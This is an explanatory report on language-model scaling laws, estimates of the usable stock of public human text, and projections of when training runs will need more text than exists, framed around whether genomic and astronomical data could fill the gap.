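# Running out of text: can genomic and astronomical data sustain the scaling of frontier AI models?

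## What does training a language model use up?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote, including web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. For years, developers have improved these models by making them bigger and training them on more text. The supply of human text is finite, so some researchers have proposed supplementing it with data that instruments record, such as DNA sequences and images of the sky, which exist in enormous volume. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a training run uses up, how it is measured, and why more of it helps.

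### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list. Most developers build the list with an algorithm called byte pair encoding. It starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a large sample of text into a new symbol, until the list reaches a chosen length. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The list for Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,000 entries. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 4.57 bytes of English per token with that list. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in their forecast *Will we run out of data?*, assume 4 bytes, or about 0.8 English words, per token. At that rate, a million tokens is about 800,000 words, or eight fairly long novels.

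In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer at every position is already in the text. The same procedure can be run on any sequence of symbols, which is why DNA is a candidate for training data.

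The score in this exercise is called the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. A model with an average loss of 1.82 does about as well as one that always gives the true token a probability of one in six. Researchers measure loss on text that the model has not trained on, because a model can lower its loss on training text by memorizing it.

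All this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in floating point operations (FLOP). Running a model on one token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about 4 more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly

C = 6ND

### Why compute alone is not enough

The standard account of how loss depends on size and data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula, a scaling law, to the results:

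L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because even a perfect predictor cannot always know which word a writer will pick. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37.

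These constants help explain the experiment that made the law famous. Hoffmann and colleagues used the compute budget of Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). By the corrected fit, Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.132, while the figures for Chinchilla are 0.081 and 0.075. Chinchilla's total is only 0.026 lower, but small differences in loss can matter a good deal. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

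Suppose now that a developer has Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and cannot get any more, so that all additional compute goes into a larger model. The size penalty shrinks, but the data penalty stays at 0.075 however large the model becomes. Putting numbers into Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives the following loss above E:

| Training compute | Only the model grows | Model and data grow equally |
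|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 times as much | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 0.083 | 0.046 |
| No limit | 0.075 | 0 |

With fixed data, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.045, the next by 0.020 and the third by 0.009. At ten times the compute, a developer who could enlarge both the model and the dataset would get only a slightly better result. At a hundred times, that developer's model would already be better than any model trained on the fixed data, however large.

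The formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, as if neither affected the value of the other. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that this led to errors of several percent when models were very large or very small for their data, and got a better fit by raising the sum of the two penalties to a common power. This version still has a floor that depends only on the data, so the argument holds. The original formula may even understate the problem. In experiments with 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss from having too little data grew with the size of the model, whereas the original formula treats it as constant. The largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, but if the trend continues at larger sizes, it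 will be harder to make up for missing text with a bigger model than the formula predicts.

### From a compute budget to a quantity of data

Since C = 6ND, doubling the data on a fixed compute budget means halving the size of the model. OpenAI researchers had earlier recommended that, given ten times the compute, developers train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so roughly 3.2 times each. Their results put the best balance near 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers call training at this balance compute-optimal.

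The ratio turns a compute budget directly into a data requirement. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and putting that into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20. Solved for D:

D = √(20C/6)

Villalobos and colleagues use this formula in their forecast. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 85,000 times Chinchilla's compute, multiplying the FLOP count by 20 and dividing by six gives 1.67 × 10²⁹. The square root of that is about 4 × 10¹⁴, so the run needs about 400 trillion tokens for a model of 20 trillion parameters. They estimate that the entire usable stock of public human text is roughly the same number of tokens.

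Data needs thus grow with the square root of compute, because the rest of the increase goes into making the model larger. A hundred times the compute requires ten times the data, which is still a large increase for a resource that people have to write.

Many developers deliberately overtrain, using more tokens per parameter than is best for the loss, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. For any ratio r of tokens to parameters, the formula becomes D = √(rC/6). Overtraining by a factor of 5 means r = 100. At the same compute, this multiplies the data requirement by √5, or about 2.2, and shrinks the model by the same factor. The run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 900 trillion tokens.

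### What has become of the 20-to-1 ratio

Later analyses support the ratio as a summary of the 2022 experiments. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the paper's other methods, but the corrected fit brought the figure back to about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%. They redid the analysis under each reading and again got about 20.

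Applying the number to other models is riskier. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number comes from a different model family, optimizer, tokenizer and data mixture than researchers use today. In the theory in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), data and model size still grow in proportion, but the ratio between them depends on coefficients that a better architecture or better data can change. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, cite a finding that higher-quality data lowers the best ratio.

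Tokens may not be the right unit for measuring training data. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models with different average token lengths and found that the best ratio of data to parameters stayed nearly constant when measured in bytes, at about 60 per parameter, but not when measured in tokens. At 4.57 bytes per token, that is 13 tokens per parameter, which would lower the requirement in the example from 400 trillion tokens to about 330 trillion.

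Extrapolation adds a larger uncertainty. Videau and colleagues report that the best ratios under the original law and under their own diverge as compute grows, differing a hundredfold at frontier compute. The data requirement scales with the square root of the ratio, so a hundredfold error in the ratio changes the requirement only tenfold. Still, 400 trillion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

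The bigger change since 2022 is in what developers try to minimize. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 training tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A company that serves a model to millions of people also uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token the model processes, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) concluded that counting this compute can justify hundreds or thousands of training tokens per parameter. Giving a model repeated attempts at a question also favors more training tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumed that a model gets several attempts at each question, and that a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Its best models were far smaller, and trained on many more tokens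 per parameter, than the 2022 rule prescribes. All the models it fitted had fewer than a billion parameters, so its projections for large runs are long extrapolations.

Developers have moved a long way in this direction. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked the reports on 257 models. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. The examples below combine figures from *Agentic Large Language Models* with those in *training tokens per parameter*, a table kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

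| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

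DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Compute depends on the parameters in use, and by that count DeepSeek-V3's ratio of tokens to parameters is 20 times the 2022 Chinchilla figure. Counted against all 671 billion parameters, the ratio is 22, close to Chinchilla's. By the formula, a ratio 20 times higher should multiply the tokens used at the same compute by √20, or about 4.5. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 4.4 times as many tokens as a run of its compute would need at 20 to 1.

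It is not an outlier. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that recent models with downloadable weights were trained at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, and found that their ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Outsiders mostly have to guess the ratio for the strongest closed models, because their developers seldom publish token counts. Villalobos and colleagues expected models near the frontier to be less overtrained than small ones, since overtraining takes the most compute at that scale. Llama 3.1-405B fits that expectation, but the mixture-of-experts models fit it less well.

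### Fresh tokens, old tokens and measurements

Training a language model uses up the novelty of the text for that model, but other models can still train on the same text. The D in the scaling law counts every token the model sees during training, including repeats, so it equals the number of unique tokens in the dataset times the number of passes, or epochs. D can be smaller than the dataset if the model trains on only part of it. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Skywork-13B had 6 trillion tokens and trained on 3.2 trillion, or 0.53 epochs.

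Every training run behind the Chinchilla law stayed under one epoch, so the law describes training on fresh text. Repeating a dataset also helps, but as Huang and colleagues note, each further pass helps less than the one before. A requirement of 400 trillion tokens therefore means 400 trillion fresh tokens, or a smaller number repeated until the total exceeds 400 trillion by enough to make up for the weaker effect of repetition.

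"Scientific data" can mean either text or measurements. A paper about a genome is text, and it already counts towards the supply of human writing. The genome itself is a measurement, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a model can take each letter as a token. An image of a galaxy is also a measurement, which a model can take in as a series of small patches. Villalobos and colleagues mention genomics among the fields that could supply orders of magnitude more data than the web, but add that it is unclear whether language models can always use such sources.

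The scaling law cannot settle that, because it assumes that the training tokens and the test text are the same kind of material. Adding a trillion letters of DNA to a training run adds a trillion tokens' worth of compute, but it may not lower the loss on English at all.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Measurements such as DNA sequences and telescope images might keep these models improving once new human text runs short. Whether they can depends on how many tokens in the measurements are worth learning from, and on how much text, if any, each of those tokens can replace.

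## How much usable human text is there?

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so the world's public text can't be counted directly. The figure of roughly 400 trillion tokens is an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, who published a first forecast in 2022 and rebuilt it in 2024. For the 2024 version, they started with all the text on the public web (the raw stock), subtracted text too poor to train on, and adjusted the total upward because good text can be used more than once. The result is the effective stock, which can be compared with the amount of text a training run needs.

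### Counting pages by counting words

The researchers used Google's search index as a stand-in for the public web and estimated the index's size from how often certain words occur. Suppose one web page in a thousand contains a particular word, and Google reports 250 million results for it. If the word is equally common in Google's index, the index holds about 250 billion pages.

The study measured the frequencies of 100 words, ranging from common to rare, in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Each word gave a separate estimate of the index's size. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

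The main weakness in Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the size of Google's index is its reliance on Google's result counts. Google's programming interface reports about twice as many results for the same words as its search page does, and they used the higher counts. Changes in vocabulary matter much less, since using word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 moved the estimate by under 10%. A 2024 article by Shepard, which they cite, puts the index at 400 billion documents, well inside their interval. Even a perfect count of the index would leave the size of the searchable web uncertain, because they expect the two to match only within a factor of 2 to 5.

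### From pages to tokens

Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, supplies the raw material for most open training datasets. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting the code that formats the page. At 4 bytes per token, the raw stock is

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes × 0.25 tokens per byte ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Every input is uncertain, so Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each one at random from a plausible range and multiplied the draws. The median was 510 trillion tokens. This is probably higher than the simple product because the range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, extends further below 4 than above it, and fewer bytes per token means more tokens.

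| Stock of text | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

The same calculation, applied to the archive's 75 billion distinct web addresses, gives a result that matches the Common Crawl figure. The more recent *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) also puts the archive at more than 100 trillion tokens. It reports over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month, but this count includes many addresses more than once.

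The researchers estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of users instead of the number of pages. Using user statistics for large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user had always written at the same rate, scaled the figure to the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total includes a lot of text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web.

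### Which text is worth training on?

Much web text is of little use for training models. Villalobos and colleagues rate one dataset above another if models trained on it perform better at a similar number of tokens. In a 2023 study they cite, Marion and colleagues used ordinary filters to cut Common Crawl text to a fifth of its size, then ranked what was left. Models performed best when trained on only the top half, a tenth of the original text, and using the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. From evidence like this, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable.

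Their other adjustment accounts for training on the same text more than once. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) suggested that this repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh tokens. Villalobos and colleagues used a range of 3 to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make.

At the middle of both ranges, a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, or about 100 trillion, is good text, and repetition makes it equivalent to about 400 trillion. Starting instead from the simple product of 440 trillion gives about 350 trillion. In a summary of the work, Villalobos and colleagues give 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

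The two adjustments nearly cancel, so the effective stock is about the same size as the raw stock. But only about a quarter of the effective stock's 400 trillion is distinct text. The rest comes from counting repeated training on that text.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 100 billion | 1,200 billion | 12 |
| Usable share of the text | 10% | 40% | 4 |
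| Bytes per token | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gain from repetition | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Bytes of text per page | 6,100 | 8,200 | 1.3 |

If the inputs vary independently, the page count accounts for about two thirds of the estimate's total uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale, and the usable share accounts for another fifth. Better figures for page length or tokenization would hardly narrow the range.

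Another problem is that duplicates could make the estimate too high. The 10 to 40% applies to deduplicated text, but the page count treats every address as a separate page, and different addresses often carry the same text. FineWeb, for example, is an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens filtered from Common Crawl. According to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blog's attempt to add up all the text in the world, removing every duplicate from FineWeb would leave only 3 to 4 trillion tokens. That is about 6% of the English text in Common Crawl, below the bottom of the assumed range.

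If the rest of the indexed web were the same, it would hold about 30 trillion distinct tokens of good text, equivalent to about 120 trillion with repetition. FineWeb's developers kept many of the duplicates on purpose, because models did worse without them. Those duplicates are already a form of repetition, so multiplying by 3 to 5 afterwards counts part of their benefit twice.

### Why the 2022 forecast changed

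In an earlier, much more pessimistic forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out in 2024 and low-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050. They assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Because curated text is scarce, this assumption limited their estimate of the high-quality stock to about 10 trillion tokens.

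Two findings from 2023 overturned that. RefinedWeb showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections, so books and papers no longer had to supply half of the high-quality training text. This raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and Muennighoff and colleagues' work on repeating training data raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these changes raised the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The 2022 estimate also covered only English, which may explain much of the remaining gap to 300 trillion.

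The first forecast was close, given its definition of high-quality text. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens in 2024 exceeded the 2022 estimate of the entire high-quality stock. Scaling continued because developers found that a much larger body of text was good enough for training. The current estimate could also prove too low if better filters recover some of the 60 to 90% of web text that it excludes.

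### A count by kind of text

Educating Silicon instead estimated each kind of text separately and added the estimates together. For books, it multiplied about 180 million titles by 90,000 words each. For speech on YouTube, it multiplied the number of videos by their average length, the share with useful speech and a normal speaking rate. Some of its estimates are below.

| Kind of text | Trillion tokens |
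|---|---|
| High-quality web pages, all languages | 60 to 160 |
| Every distinct book | 21 |
| Books that Google has scanned | 4.8 |
| YouTube speech, transcribed | 7 |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 |
| Academic articles | 1 |
| Public computer code | 0.8 |
| Posts on Twitter | 11 |
| Posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform | 38 |
| Posts on Facebook | 140 |
| Stored instant messages | 650 |
| Stored email | 1,200 |

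According to the blog, developers could gather at most about 100 to 200 trillion tokens of usable public text. This estimate doesn't add anything for training on the same text more than once, so it is comparable to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good-quality text. The two estimates agree well, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the blog's largest item, web pages beyond Common Crawl, rests on self-described "extremely crude reasoning".

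The table also shows that sources outside the web would add relatively little text. All academic articles come to about a fifteenth of Llama 3's training set. Books are the largest reserve of carefully edited prose, and Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books*, reports that AI companies buy printed books, including rare ones, scan them and then destroy them. But every book ever published would add only about a fifth to the 100 trillion tokens of good web text. Court records are public, but at 10 cents a page, downloading the US federal collection would cost about a billion dollars.

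Published datasets are far smaller than these totals. RedPajama-Data-v2, an open dataset from 2023, has 30 trillion tokens, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens as the typical range for training data. Developers who want only public-domain or openly licensed text have much less available. The Common Pile, a collection restricted to such text, has 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each.

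### Private messages and closed platforms

By these estimates, people have written far more text in private or behind logins than on the searchable web. To work out how much text closed platforms hold, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount on a few large platforms and divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, which gives a total of roughly 3,000 trillion. The same calculation gives 580 trillion from Instagram, 1,370 trillion from Twitter, and 140 trillion from Reddit, which is public and served as a check. The geometric mean is 760 trillion, but the four totals differ by as much as a factor of twenty, so this figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

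Instant messages add about the same amount. In 2020, Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day, and messages in a WhatsApp sample averaged 5.66 words. From these figures, Villalobos and colleagues estimate 4.5 tokens per message, 165 trillion tokens a year, and a total stock of over a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. But at their own rate of 0.8 words per token, the average message would have about 7 tokens, and the yearly total would be nearer 260 trillion. Educating Silicon's estimate of the stock is lower, at 650 trillion tokens, partly because it assumes companies keep only about three years of messages.

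Developers are unlikely to use much of this text. Villalobos and colleagues say training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected such a use, and they foresee legal challenges. Competing companies also each hold part of it, so no single developer could collect it all. The text is also unlikely to be as good as web pages, token for token. Educating Silicon cites a report that Meta left its users' data out of Llama 3's training set, even though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had boasted that the data exceeded all of Common Crawl. Using all of the text would postpone a shortage by only about a year and a half.

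### Sites that turn crawlers away

Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages they may visit. Compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and used archived copies to track each domain's rules monthly from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a token as restricted if its domain fully blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive.

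About 1% of the tokens in these datasets were restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7% were by April 2024. Among the domains that contributed the most text, the restricted share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20 and 33%. Within that group, it rose fastest for news sites, from 3% to nearly 45% of their text.

These figures overstate what any one developer loses, because a site that blocks only OpenAI still counts as restricted for everyone. Among C4's largest domains, robots.txt fully blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens and Meta's from 4.1%. But Longpre and colleagues also found that sites holding 45 to 55% of all tokens in the three datasets restrict crawling or AI use in their terms of service. Most crawlers ignore such terms, but if courts enforced them, the usable stock could fall by about half.

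Later surveys mostly count sites instead of tokens, so they do not extend the 2024 series directly. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Of these sites, 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. By comparison, 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Among news outlets, 34.2% blocked GPTBot, as did 55.4% of those that a media-rating site scored high for factual reporting. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar split in May 2025, when 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

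The loss from robots.txt is small in volume. Removing 7% of 510 trillion tokens leaves 474 trillion, a negligible change compared with the interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. New blocks also don't affect copies that developers already have. Over 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, came from domains that now block Common Crawl, but the dataset still contains them.

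The effect of crawler blocks on quality is harder to judge. So far, they have made good journalism scarcer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in its 2020 release and only 0.26% in 2025. But the share of FineWeb that passed the educational filter rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

AI companies can regain access to some of these sources by paying for it. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block others. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI expects copyright law to work in much the same way, with little effect on the total volume of text but a larger effect on books and reputable news.

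The spread of blocking depends partly on technical defaults. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of how startups' websites treat AI crawlers, cites earlier research that found a surge of new rules followed by slower growth. One deterrent to blocking is that robots.txt cannot separate training from search. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, notes that over a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a site that refuses training may also vanish from search results. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has introduced a robots.txt line that lets sites state separate preferences for training and search, and it plans to add the line to the files it manages for customers. Site owners often leave such choices to their software. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing systems and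 search-optimization tools generate at least 10% of all robots.txt files. A few companies could therefore change the rules for a large part of the web at once.

### New pages, and who writes them

The web is growing, but more slowly than developers' demand for text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate growth of 0 to 10% a year from conflicting evidence. The amount of text on an average page and the number of internet users each grow by 2 to 4% a year, but Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade. That may be partly because old pages disappear, since 2 to 16% of links break each year. At 10% a year, the stock of text would grow by about 60% in five years. If it grew by 20% a year instead, it would be only 2.4 times larger after a decade than at 10%, and the largest training datasets have been growing by that factor every year.

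Paying people to write more would be possible but expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

A rising share of new web pages is written or edited with AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used a program that detects AI-written text to check 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed, which roughly indicates its false-positive rate. By early 2026, it flagged 9.4% of pages on .com sites, 4.6% on .org sites and about 1% on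 .edu and .gov sites.

This is a minor loss to the existing stock, and many of the flagged pages may be human writing that a chatbot polished. It matters more for the growth of the stock. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. If the web grows by 5% a year and machines write a third of the new text, the supply of human text grows by little more than 3% a year. Developers may still find uses for the machine-written text.

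### Languages with little web text

The totals so far combine all the world's languages, which are very unevenly represented. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl. Among the million most visited sites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found 50.5% English, 6.2% Japanese and 6.0% Spanish. Chinese has over a billion speakers but accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to figures from the tracking service W3Techs cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

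If Chinese has the same share of tokens, the indexed web holds about 6.6 trillion tokens of it. If the usual one-fifth of those are good enough to train on, that leaves about 1.3 trillion, less than a tenth of what Llama 3 used. These shares are disputed. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet estimated in 2023 that only about 20% of web content was in English. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if this is right, and Common Crawl and Google miss most of the non-English content, the total stock could be 2.25 times larger, with all of the extra text in languages other than English.

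Much of what Chinese speakers write sits on closed platforms. Educating Silicon puts Weibo posts alone at 38 trillion tokens, several times the estimate for all Chinese text on the indexed web. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, do not share data with outside developers, who have to train on lower-quality sources. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028. The plan covers fields such as manufacturing, energy, health care and autonomous driving, so it seems likely to supply specialist records more than the everyday writing on closed platforms.

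## When will training runs need more text than exists?

The effective stock of public text is roughly 400 trillion tokens. In 2024, the largest datasets with published sizes had 10 to 15 trillion. When they reach 400 trillion depends mainly on how fast they grow, which Villalobos and colleagues projected in two ways.

### Projecting the demand for text

Their first projection continues the past trend. They took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time. Datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0. The projection starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024. OpenAI and Google had not published dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but estimates put the compute for each at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 13 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter. Four years of growth from the starting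 point gives

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

in 2028, and a fifth year gives nearly 800 trillion. The trend therefore passes 400 trillion during 2028.

Datasets can't keep growing at the same rate for long unless compute grows to match, and chip production, electricity and money all limit compute. For their second projection, Villalobos and colleagues therefore took an earlier forecast of the compute used in the largest training runs and converted it into dataset sizes, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections agree until about 2030, when growth in the compute-based one starts to slow. With equal weight on each, the median estimate is 2028 for the year when a single run would use the whole effective stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

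Fivefold overtraining raises the demand for text 2.2-fold at the same compute. Demand grows by about that much each year, so the shortage arrives about a year earlier, with a training run of roughly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Newer compute figures lead to similar dates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that growth rate, the largest runs would reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2027 and about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's compute, in mid-2028.

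Developers will have to repeat text well before 2028. Only about 100 trillion tokens of the effective stock are distinct, and the 2.4-fold trend passes that level in late 2026 or early 2027. After that, datasets can keep growing at the same rate only if developers repeat good text, accept worse text, or find other data.

### How many years does more data buy?

Suppose the largest dataset has D₀ tokens today and grows by a factor g each year. It reaches the stock S after t years, when D₀ × gᵗ = S, so

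t = ln(S/D₀) / ln g

If the stock turns out to be k times larger, ln(kS/D₀) replaces ln(S/D₀), which adds ln k to the numerator. The extra time is

Δt = ln k / ln g

At 2.4-fold annual growth, ln g is 0.875, so doubling the stock delays the crossing by 0.8 years and multiplying it by ten delays it by 2.6 years. These delays don't depend on the size of today's datasets or of the stock, so they hold even if the estimate of 400 trillion tokens is badly wrong. A rough estimate of the stock therefore still gives a fairly narrow range of dates. Raising it from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens moves the crossing by only 2.6 years.

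The growth rate matters more, and estimates of it differ. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that language datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. Another Epoch AI page gives 3.7-fold. If compute grew fourfold a year and developers kept the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, datasets would double each year.

| Stock multiplied by | Years bought at 2.0-fold growth | At 2.4-fold | At 2.7-fold | At 3.7-fold |
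|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

A new source of data has to be enormous to sustain growth for long. Even if it increased usable data a thousandfold and every token were as good as text, it would support less than eight years of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

The formula also applies to methods that get more out of each token. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.3. Nobody knows how much of that improvement comes from using less data. If all of it did, it would roughly cancel the growth in demand, and text would not run out on this schedule.

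### The forecast against published token counts

Some developers of open-weight models publish how many tokens they trained on. The table compares several of the larger counts with the 2.4-fold trend.

| Year | Trend (trillion tokens) | Published counts (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | Llama 3.1-405B: 15.6; DeepSeek-V3: 14.8 |
| 2025 | 24 | Llama 4 Scout: 40; Qwen3: 36; Kimi K2: 15.5 |
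| 2026 | 58 | GLM-5: 28.5 |
| 2027 | 138 | |
| 2028 | 332 | |

In 2025, the token counts that Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba reported for Qwen3 were both well above the trend's projection. Meta's was 2.6 times its count for Llama 3.1-405B the year before. But neither dataset consisted entirely of human writing. Llama 4 Scout's included images and video, and Qwen3's included text that earlier Qwen models had generated. In 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, about half of what the trend projects for the largest dataset that year.

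That shortfall is weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecast is about the largest training runs, and companies that keep their models closed probably carry those out. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. It can therefore report only that leading models train on "tens of trillions of tokens".

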